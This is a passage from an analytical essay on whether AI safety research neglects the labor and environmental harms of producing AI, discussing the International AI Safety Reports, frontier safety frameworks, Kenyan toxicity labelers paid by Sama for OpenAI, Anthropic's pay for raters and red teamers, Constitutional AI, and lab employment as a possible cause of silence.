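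The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) nevertheless had a substantial section on the environment. The report called general-purpose AI a "moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to global environmental impacts. It estimated that data centers and data networks produced about 1 percent of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and that AI used 10 to 28 percent of data centers' energy. Multiplying the two gave AI a 0.1 to 0.28 percent share of those emissions, though the exact figure depends on how clean the electricity is.

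The section covered manufacturing as well as electricity. In 2023 an Intel chip plant in Arizona withdrew about 10.6 billion liters of water and consumed 1.9 billion of them. Making, transporting and disposing of hardware and buildings can account for up to half of a model's total emissions. The section also included material that could embarrass technology companies, reporting that Google's emissions had risen 48 percent since 2019 and warning that the carbon offsets such companies rely on do not always reduce emissions.

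Data work got much less space. One paragraph, in a section on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research, described "ghost work", the mostly hidden labor that supports AI model development. It listed precarious contracts, erratic schedules, heavy workloads and exposure to graphic content that can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder, and said the work can also give people opportunities. It cited research on these conditions but gave no figures for pay or the number of workers. The main evidence gap the section identified was how to help poorer countries catch up in AI research, not anything about the workers.

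The 2025 edition also contains a better example of undone science than the shortage of safety papers. It reports that most developers of general-purpose AI do not disclose how much energy their commercial models use. Hardware manufacturers provide too little data for anyone to estimate the emissions from making AI chips, partly to protect their manufacturing secrets. People outside the companies want this research, but the companies that hold the necessary data have a reason to withhold it. Anyone trying to calculate a leading model's footprint would face this obstacle, including safety researchers.

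*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped the environment as a subject and covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The chapter on risks now has sections on misuse, malfunctions, the labor market and human autonomy. The labor market section covers AI's effects on employment, which are behavior harms, but not the jobs involved in making AI.

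The 2026 edition mentions data workers in its description of how companies build AI. They help developers collect and clean data, a process that can be "labour-intensive" and is sensitive to labor costs and to rules on cross-border contracting. The executive summary mentions energy as a possible bottleneck for further progress. Both passages treat labor and energy as resources for developers, while an earlier edition also treated them as sources of harm.

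Bengio wrote in his foreword that the report had narrowed its scope because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower scope would let it complement other efforts, including a new United Nations panel. He did not say that environmental damage was unimportant. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 2026), published in July, has a section on security, systems and environmental implications.

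This explanation fits the environment better than it fits labor. The footnote does not list data work among the dropped topics, and the table of contents has no section on it. The foreword refers to "extensive consultation" but does not identify who wanted the narrower scope. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies reviewed drafts, but so did civil-society organizations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. The change is compatible with pressure from industry but is not evidence of it.

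### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies that build advanced models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The company promises that if tests show a model has reached a threshold, it will add safeguards before going further.

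Silva and Oduro say these frameworks converge on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. They note two partial exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes harm from ordinary use, such as discriminatory results. Both exceptions add to the harms a model can cause through its behavior, but neither concerns how a company makes its models. Silva and Oduro examined what makes a company act, so a passing mention of energy or contractors elsewhere in a framework would not contradict their account.

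A document of this type is poorly suited to covering the harms of producing AI. A capability threshold is based on what a finished or nearly finished model can do. By the time a company has a model to test, its contractors have already labeled the data and the power plant has burned the gas. More capable models tend to need more electricity, but the burden on neighbors depends on the size and location of the plant rather than on specific capabilities such as answering virology questions. A company could set other thresholds, such as a minimum wage for raters or a limit on emissions per training run, but these would be rules for suppliers and data centers rather than tests of a model.

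Companies may disclose costs elsewhere that their safety frameworks leave out. Google reports its emissions, and Meta has published an estimate of 11,380 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for training its Llama 3 models, according to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. But the frameworks do show that companies do not treat these costs as part of "safety", so the public learns nothing about them when a model passes a safety review.

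Silva and Oduro make the stronger claim that the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and that those tests then shape which research gets funded and published. If so, a subject that companies leave out of their frameworks would also get less attention in academic research. Their data can't establish this, because they took their definition of safety from the frameworks, so the papers they counted were bound to resemble the frameworks to some extent. Even so, the dangers that dominate the frameworks were rare in those papers, so any influence the frameworks have on conference research is weak.

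### Exceptions

The environmental section of the 2025 report is the clearest case of work done under the name of AI safety that gathered evidence on the harms of producing AI. Another is Schön and colleagues' report on environmental risks, which came out of a German project called "Systemic and Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence", funded by the federal research ministry. Schön and colleagues work for a computing society and may not think of themselves as safety researchers. But whoever designed the project saw no conflict between studying threats to humanity's survival and commissioning a study of mines, water and electronic waste.

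An older exception is a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, a frontier lab. It has a heading for "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms", and its co-authors include Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AI alignment at DeepMind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their main headings for ethics risks from this paper, so their comparison counts environmental harm as an ethics subject partly because of a list that a safety researcher helped to write.

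The position paper *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues, in language close to the critics' own, that rich countries control the infrastructure and set the rules for AI, leaving poorer countries "data-colonialised" and dependent. Yet it also describes poorer countries as consumers rather than producers of AI innovations, which overlooks the Kenyan and Malagasy workers who help to produce them. As its title implies, the paper asks safety researchers to take up a subject that it presents as neglected in their field.

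Of the thousands of AI safety papers, only a few are known to discuss the harm done in producing AI. Those few are enough to refute the claim that safety researchers never discuss this harm, but they are weak evidence against the claim that safety researchers rarely study it.

### Which silence the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the view that AI safety research mentions labor only in passing. Writers in the field know about underpaid and traumatized data workers, and the 2025 report described them accurately. But safety researchers have seldom investigated their working conditions, and the field's usual methods could not have revealed them. Many individual papers may not mention labor at all, but proving this would require searching their full texts, which neither of the two large studies did.

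The field's most prominent report covered the environment in detail, then dropped it the following year and gave a reason. Critics who blame that decision on ties to the labs have to show that the stated reason was not the real one, or that the ties made it persuasive. For data work they have the opposite problem, because the field has given hardly any reason for its silence.

The critics' second premise, that safety research "says little" about production harm, is therefore true only in the sense that safety researchers rarely study it, since they do acknowledge it. This weaker reading is enough for the critics' argument, but they then have to explain why people who know about these harms, and sometimes write about them, so seldom make them the subject of their research.

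## The data workers behind safety training

Safety researchers can more plausibly treat mines and power plants as outside their field than the work of people who rate, label and provoke AI systems to make them safer. Researchers design many of these tasks and sometimes hire the workers themselves, so if the work injures someone, safety research has caused one of the harms of producing AI.

### Rating, labeling and red teaming

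Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a conversation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic did it. A worker types a request, the model offers two responses, and the worker picks the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continues from that response, with a new choice at every turn. Researchers then train a second model, called a preference model, to score responses in a way that predicts the workers' choices. If response A scores Δ points more than response B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

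1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

If one response scores a point higher than another, there is a predicted 73 percent chance that a worker will prefer it. The researchers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Workers who rate helpfulness mostly read ordinary text, such as advice, explanations and edited documents.

In toxicity labeling, workers read passages of text and mark each one as, for example, hate speech or sexual abuse. Engineers use the labeled passages to train a filter that recognizes similar material. The company can then block a chatbot's harmful answers before users see them, or remove toxic text from the data for its next model. Labelers have little control over what they read, and much of it is disturbing because training the filter requires examples of the worst material.

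Red teamers write the harmful conversations themselves. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes instructions that asked workers to "make the AI behave badly". After each message, the worker chose the more harmful of two responses and the conversation continued from there, so it tended to get worse. The researchers used these choices to train the preference model to penalize harmful responses. A red teamer can avoid a subject she finds unbearable, but she succeeds only by getting the model to produce something offensive or dangerous.

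### OpenAI's contracts in Kenya

The development of ChatGPT's toxicity filter is a well-documented case of harm from this kind of work. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers.

Sama, a San Francisco company that has data workers in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" business, employed the workers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen people labeled the passages in three teams, one for each subject.

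OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 of that, or 11 to 16 percent. Most were junior labelers, who received a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the higher amounts. The top of that range is about 30 percent of what OpenAI paid. Sama also said the $12.50 covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

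Three Sama employees told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a single sexual scene. They were entitled to counseling but described the sessions as unhelpful and rare, because Sama pressed them to be more productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually and in groups.

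OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a detection tool that it eventually built into ChatGPT, so nobody disputes that the labeling served a safety purpose. The evidence on pay is strong because it comes from contracts and payslips. The four interviews show that the work harmed some people, but not how many of the three dozen workers it harmed.

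In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect such images and had not opened them. Within weeks Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Employees told Perrigo that managers had instead attributed the cancellation to TIME's report that month on Sama's content moderation for Facebook.

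The cancellation ended the workers' exposure to this material, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. The bonus had made up 29 percent of a junior labeler's salary and bonus combined. One employee recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

### Pay, health and organizing since 2025

The December 2025 survey of Kenyan data workers by Wilson and colleagues suggests that pay has not improved much. Roughly half the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who worked 50 hours a week and earned $250 a month, the middle of the most common pay band, would make about $1.15 an hour. That is less than the lowest wage Perrigo reported from the OpenAI project four years earlier.

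Of the 134 respondents, 79 said they had worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI. Some may have been counting work through contractors such as Sama. Half of the 79 saw graphic content every day, compared with about a third of the others. The questionnaire did not separate current from past employers, so the difference doesn't show that working for a technology company increases exposure.

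The survey did not measure workers' health. Wilson and colleagues cite studies that found high stress, secondary trauma and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder among content moderators, mostly in social media. Toxicity labelers read similar material, so they probably face similar risks, but these studies don't measure how many labelers become ill.

Data workers have also begun to organize. Kenya has a data workers' collective, and Mophat Okinyi, who once labeled text for OpenAI's filter, is affiliated with Techworker Community Africa in Nairobi. In the United States, CWA speaks for data workers such as Kirn Gill II, who rates search quality for Google products through the contractor Telus. The union describes long chains of suppliers between technology companies and the workers. These chains make bargaining harder because the direct employer can raise wages only as far as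 its contract with the client allows.

### What Anthropic's researchers reported

Both of Anthropic's 2022 papers on human feedback describe workers in the United States. The researchers recruited most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork.

Bai and colleagues say they tried to pay everyone "significantly above the minimum wage in California", but give no rate. MTurk pays by the task, so a slow model reduces a worker's hourly earnings. When workers pointed out that one type of model was slow, the researchers raised the pay. They warned red teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to helpfulness tasks. In the red-team instructions, the researchers also told workers to keep all details of the project confidential. Such a rule protects unpublished research, but could also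 discourage people from talking about their working conditions.

Ganguli and colleagues report that 324 workers made 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful output from a model between November 2021 and June 2022, a period that includes the Kenyan project. The 307 workers on MTurk received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, which put pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. But at the lower rate, anyone who took more than half an hour per set earned less than the minimum. The 17 Upwork workers received at least $20 an hour.

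OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyan labeling, not far below the $15 that Anthropic's lowest rate was meant to provide. The workers' earnings differed much more, because only a small part of OpenAI's payment reached the labelers. The comparison is rough, since Sama also had to pay for offices and supervisors, and living costs differ between Nairobi and the United States. But it suggests that a lab can pay a contractor close to an American minimum wage without knowing what the worker gets.

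Ganguli and colleagues also sought advice from people who had worked on the safety of content moderators. One recommendation was to pay workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of seeing harmful material. Anthropic did this for the Upwork workers who read and tagged finished conversations. These reviewers could also preview a transcript and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. Anthropic continued to pay the much larger group of MTurk red teamers by the task.

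The researchers report that red teamers enjoyed the task and "did not experience significant negative emotions". Their published survey is weak evidence for this. The average score for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the survey collected 49 responses from 15 people and asked about reviewing transcripts. The researchers also sent it through the chat channel they used to manage the work. About 50 red teamers produced some 80 percent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each. They had the most exposure, but most of them worked through MTurk, which the survey did not cover.

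The project could probably have afforded better protection for its workers. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the workers' labor cost at least $60,000, and that engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that amount. By that estimate, doubling the workers' pay would have added about a tenth or less to the project's cost.

### What recent system cards disclose

A system card is a document in which a company describes how it trained and tested a new model. In its 2025 card for Claude 4, Anthropic says that it hires people through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It promises to use only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", but the card does not give a wage.

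The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Anthropic zero points for disclosing how its data workers are treated, because the company did not disclose their pay. The center acknowledged that Anthropic had published significant information about protections, including wellbeing standards for vendors. Anthropic's standard contract required vendors to meet the minimum expectations in those standards but only to "consider" the best practices.

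The score measures a company's openness and is weak evidence of how well it treats people. The center's example of a full answer describes an imaginary vendor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, less than the 21,000 that Sama paid its junior labelers.

The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 has almost the same passage, according to ConductAtlas, an online archive of company policies. In the earlier card, Anthropic said the wellness standards were in a services agreement, which it publishes on its website, but in the newer one it says they are in "procurement contracts". The standards may not have changed, but a reader of the card can no longer tell where to find them. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also have sections on crowd workers. The section in the Opus 5 card is less than a page long.

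Anthropic's researchers published rates of pay in 2022, while its system card three years later contained only a general promise. In 2022 they also thanked workers at Surge AI, MTurk and Upwork by name, but the company told the Stanford center that details of its data vendors were proprietary. Anthropic's stated reason is commercial secrecy, which fits the critics' view that a lab's interests limit what the public learns. Part of the change may also come from the type of document, since a research paper has to explain its methods in more detail than a system card does.

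### AI feedback as a substitute

If a model could judge harmful answers itself, fewer people would have to read them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested a way of doing this in *Constitutional AI*. They used prompts designed to draw out harmful answers from a model trained only to be helpful. They then told the model to criticize each answer according to a written principle and rewrite it, and trained a model on the rewritten answers. This newly trained model then produced pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, also using written principles. These choices replaced human ratings of harm in the preference model, and the rest of the training continued as before.

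For the earlier paper, workers had made about 44,000 comparisons of harmful answers. The new method needed no such comparisons for training, but workers had still supplied the helpfulness ratings and many of the harmful prompts, and they also compared the finished models.

In the paper's introduction, Bai and colleagues give four motivations: to supervise AI with the help of other AI, to stop models from evading sensitive questions, to make the rules for a model's behavior easier to see, and to save time when the rules change. Workers' welfare is not among them. It appears only near the end, where they mention as a benefit that developers "may no longer need an army of human red teamers" to do "rather unsavory work". They also warn there that developers could release models that people have not observed enough.

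Anthropic gave workers slightly more prominence four months later, in its April 2023 policy memo *Constitutional AI*. The memo lists three reasons why the method matters. The third is that it is easier to scale up, partly because it is cheaper and faster and partly because it does not expose workers to offensive answers. Anthropic's researchers had therefore noticed the benefit to workers, but the documents contain no evidence that they developed the method for that reason.

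AI feedback has not ended the work either, since Anthropic's system cards from 2025 and 2026 still describe people rating answers and attacking models. Where it replaces people, it spares them distressing material but may take away their income. The Kenyan labelers objected to losing their project even though it had hurt some of them. Higher pay, shorter exposure and better counseling would have helped them in ways that automation could not.

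### Responsibility for the workers

Safety researchers have a weaker excuse for leaving the treatment of data workers to other academic fields than they do for mining or water use. Researchers who write the instructions, choose the platform and set the pay are responsible for the people who do the task.

This responsibility does not oblige them to make data work a research topic. Psychologists who pay volunteers normally report how they treated them without studying their working conditions. By that standard, Ganguli and colleagues did much of what readers could expect, although they drew too strong a conclusion about wellbeing from their survey. Their paper is one of the exceptions to the field's silence about labor. They wrote it as employees of a frontier lab, so they had a reason to protect their employer but also knew details that an outsider would have struggled to get.

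Voluntary disclosure is still a poor guide to conditions across the industry, because companies that treat workers well have more reason to describe how they treat them. Anthropic's two papers cover people its researchers recruited in the United States and could contact directly. The public learned about the Kenyan labelers from a journalist who had leaked documents and anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not disclose which outsourcing companies it used.

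It is less clear whether OpenAI's own researchers knew what the labelers earned or how the work affected them. In March 2022 a labeler in Kenya wrote to ask them whether to mark a story as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document. The message shows only that labelers could put questions to the researchers.

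## Employment at frontier labs as an explanation

Suppose an OpenAI researcher had read the Kenyan labeler's question and decided to write a paper about how the work affected the labelers. Her job could have prevented this. OpenAI might not have hired someone inclined to write such a paper. Her managers might have refused her the time, or reviewers might have blocked publication. She might also have kept quiet to protect her shares and her career.

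### Hiring, resources, review and fear

Hiring could explain why lab researchers are silent about labor and environmental costs, even if no one suppresses the topic. Labs recruit people who can train and test models, and most of them never planned to interview data workers. If this selection effect explains the silence, researchers ignored these costs before they joined a lab and will go on ignoring them after they leave.

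Some evidence suggests that training shapes researchers' interests before an employer can. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 percent of them academics. Respondents rated ways of investigating four risks. Technical researchers had a weaker preference for studying people over automated methods than researchers who combine technical and social questions. The survey did not ask about data work, but a company that hires mostly technical researchers will probably have few who think of interviewing its contractors' staff.

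Career advice also affects who applies. 80,000 Hours, a careers service from the effective altruism movement, advertises lab jobs, including some outside safety. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen objects that the service sends idealistic readers to the labs without enough warning. A staff member replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers.

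Managers could keep a subject out of research by giving it no staff or computing power. A researcher can interview data workers without computing power, but she would need paid time and access to the company's contractors. She might also need an ethics board. Interviewees in industry and at nonprofits told Bo and colleagues that the lack of formal ethics review hampers research with people. If resources are the obstacle, published work should concentrate on problems whose solutions help the company, and some researchers should return to their shelved projects after leaving.

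Companies also check papers before employees submit them, usually to protect sensitive information. A reviewer who wanted to protect the company's image could block a paper or ask for changes. Such interference would leave the clearest evidence, such as a withdrawn draft or a university co-author who knows what happened.

Fear is harder to detect, because someone who never starts a paper leaves no draft. A researcher may keep quiet because she owns shares in her employer, has promised not to disparage it, or hopes to work for one of its rivals. If such fears do silence people, some of them would probably speak up after leaving, when they have less to lose. The hope of a future job could also silence people who have never worked at a lab.

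### How many safety researchers work at labs

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that 604 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. Of these, 40 were at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together 15 percent of the total. Each organization's figure was an "intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One reader commented that DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another argued from past revisions that the total was probably too low by 50 to 100 percent.

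Olson (2026) reported a much higher count in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis had found 15. Six months of hiring can hardly explain that difference, so the two counts must use different definitions of safety work.

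Using Olson's figure for the labs in the 2025 analysis raises the labs' share of technical safety staff from 15 to about 42 percent. The higher figure is probably too high, since a looser definition would also add safety staff outside the labs. Most technical safety researchers therefore probably work outside the labs, where no lab manager can turn down their projects or block their papers. Employment can explain their silence only indirectly, for example if they want a job at a lab or access to its models.

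The labs' share is even smaller in policy and advocacy, where researchers may be better prepared to study labor or the environment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 500 people in these areas, including 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind. The count is broad, since it includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry.

Many newcomers enter the field through training programs. The best known is MATS, which pairs trainees with mentors from labs, nonprofits and government. It had trained 446 people before its summer 2026 program, and about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. There is no reliable public count of how many work at frontier labs. A rough estimate covering nearly 650 alumni of nine programs, including MATS, put about 30 (4.5 percent) in lab jobs outside the safety teams. It left out alumni who had joined the safety teams, who matter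 most to this explanation.

### What companies gain from safety research

Labs have commercial reasons to support some kinds of safety research more than others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about improving human feedback and 24 percent were about interpreting the inner workings of models. Only three papers covered the subjects that Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to keep neglecting: small models built to misbehave so that people can study them, dangers from AI systems interacting with one another, and systems designed to be safe from the start. These counts don't describe the labs' current research.

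Delaney and colleagues included only research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, so the absence of labor and the environment from their 11 categories is not evidence of neglect. The study is more useful for its account of incentives, in which a company benefits from safety research that improves its reputation, helps it comply with regulations or makes its products more useful, as training on human feedback did.

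The same reasoning suggests that labs would treat research on energy differently from research on labor. A more efficient model costs less to run, so a company has a reason to study efficiency even if it doesn't care about the climate. A study of how little its contractors pay their workers would embarrass the company and might raise its costs. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of founders and employees out of their analysis, but acknowledged that these might lead a company to do more safety research than its business interests alone would justify.

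*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to bias declined. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, or copyright. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because companies are best placed to see what goes wrong with their products but have the most to lose from publicizing it. According to the paper, companies also increasingly keep their findings to themselves.

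However, only 6 percent of university papers covered the same high-stakes matters. If commercial incentives were the main reason for the gap, the university share should have been much higher. Bias research fits the explanation more closely, because by the end of the period only academics were still studying it. Almost all the harms in the study come from how models behave. Copyright is the main exception, since developers copy people's work to train their models. The study is therefore better evidence that company research can drift away from the public's problems than that it avoids studying data workers or power plants.

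### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Google told Gebru, then co-leader of its ethical AI team, to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which discussed the environmental costs of producing AI. Bender, a co-author, gave a draft to a reporter. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the four kinds of risk the draft covered: environmental and financial costs, biased and unmanageable training data, misdirected research, and text that fools people.

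For the environmental costs, Gebru and her co-authors relied on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one language model, including an automated search for the best design, would emit the equivalent of 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as five American cars emit over their lifetimes. A single training run for a version of BERT, a model used in Google's search engine, emitted about 650 kilograms. The draft argued that such models mostly benefit wealthy organizations, while climate change does the most harm to marginalized communities.

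Gebru gave her account in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. A week before her vacation, her manager's manager called her to a meeting and ordered her to retract it by November 27. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them. She wrote a detailed reply and got no answer.

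Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave a different account to staff. He wrote that reviewers had received the paper one day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that the team had submitted it without waiting for their comments. The reviewers then decided that it "ignored too much relevant research". His first example was that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work "showing much greater efficiencies". His other example was recent research on reducing bias.

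Some evidence suggests that this was not an ordinary review. The draft cited 128 works and mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. According to Information Age, protesting employees claimed that Google had initially approved the paper through its internal process. Dean's own email partly supports their claim, since it mentions an approval before the full review.

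The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. On December 2, 2020, she announced that Google had forced her out. Dean wrote that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he had consulted about the paper, and had said she would otherwise leave and agree on an end date. He said Google accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and had expected to discuss her conditions after her vacation. According to Fortune (2020), she says Google fired her for sending colleagues an email that urged them to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing.

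The case is direct evidence that a company's publication review can extend to claims about environmental costs. It is weaker evidence that those claims caused the conflict, because Google also objected to the section on bias, the short notice and the email. The paper still came out in 2021. That year DeepMind, which Google owned, published the paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that listed environmental harms among the risks of language models.

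Gebru worked in AI ethics, so her case does not show a lab silencing a safety researcher. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on other ethics researchers at technology companies. Safety researchers may also have been deterred, but showing this would require evidence that some of them had planned to write about energy and dropped those plans after 2020.

### Economic research at OpenAI

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes a December 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had allegedly become "more guarded" about releasing its economists' negative findings, such as evidence on the jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September and joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of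 Silencing Research*, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Both articles repeat WIRED's reporting, which relied partly on unnamed sources, so neither is independent evidence for it.

Job loss from AI is a behavior harm, and Cunningham worked on economics rather than safety at OpenAI. But a company that holds back bad news about jobs would have much the same reason to hold back a study of underpaid labelers. The dispute also became public within about three months of Cunningham's departure, which suggests that limits on publication are hard to keep secret once employees quit over them.

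### Shares, contracts and future jobs

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign and described the agreements to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

Kokotajlo had already risked the money, so he had little reason to hold back other criticism. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, as the company turned toward products. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned with a similar complaint and went to Anthropic. Neither is known for complaining about data work or energy use. If fear had kept these subjects out of their work, their departures would have been a good opportunity to raise them.

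Contracts can also make it harder to change jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was enforcing clauses that bar some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. Someone who quits in protest could therefore spend up to a year away from the most advanced models.

Leading researchers are also hard to replace, which gives them some protection. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes companies that pay a few of them hundreds of millions of dollars and let them post fairly freely online. After some researchers criticized a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition about "pacing the frontier". *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon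 resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction. Several colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his concerns (Curi, 2026).

About three weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. The three denied any misconduct and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests above safety. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their open letter, which warned that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Employees who saw the firings have more reason to be careful, whichever side is right about the information.

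Lab employees are clearly willing to criticize their employers, but they could still be afraid to raise some subjects. A company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe can't easily forbid its staff to talk about extinction, and it has made no comparable promise about data labelers or people who live near a power plant. But it is a graver accusation to say that an employer might help to kill everyone than that its contractors underpay people, and someone who risks a job over extinction could presumably bring up wages too. The simpler explanation is that these employees think extinction matters more.

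### Google's estimate for Gemini

In August 2025 Google published a paper, co-written by Jeff Dean, on the environmental cost of using its Gemini chatbot. It estimated that the median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, down 33-fold in a year. Employees of a company that builds frontier models can therefore publish detailed research on a harm from producing AI.

This counts only a little against the critics. The paper left out the energy used in training and did not come from a safety team. It was also good publicity for Google, which had objected to a paper that stressed the environmental impact of large models and five years later released one that made the impact of using them look small. A company that screened research for its effect on its image would make the same choices. But Dean's complaint in 2020 was that Gebru's draft overlooked gains in efficiency, and he could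 fairly say that the later figures supported him.

### The missing case

No published account describes a frontier lab stopping a safety researcher from writing about data work, mining, energy or water. Ellen, who opposes safety researchers working at labs at all, suggested that lab employees could blow the whistle on the exploitation of gig workers and on environmental pollution. But Ellen knew of no researcher who had decided to blow the whistle on a lab, and did not think AI's pollution was yet "that notable" compared with the fossil fuel industry's.

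Confidentiality rules may have hidden some cases of labs blocking safety researchers' papers on labor or the environment. But former employees have revealed OpenAI's exit agreements and its alleged limits on economic research despite such rules. If labs often blocked these papers, at least one case would probably have come out by now. Censorship is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the researchers' silence on these subjects.

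Hiring, the choice of projects and self-censorship are still possible explanations, because none of them requires a lab to block a paper. Outsiders can't see the project proposals that managers turn down, but they could test the effect of hiring by comparing what safety researchers published before and after joining a lab. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for work on labor or environmental costs.

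## Funding from lab investors and staff as an explanation

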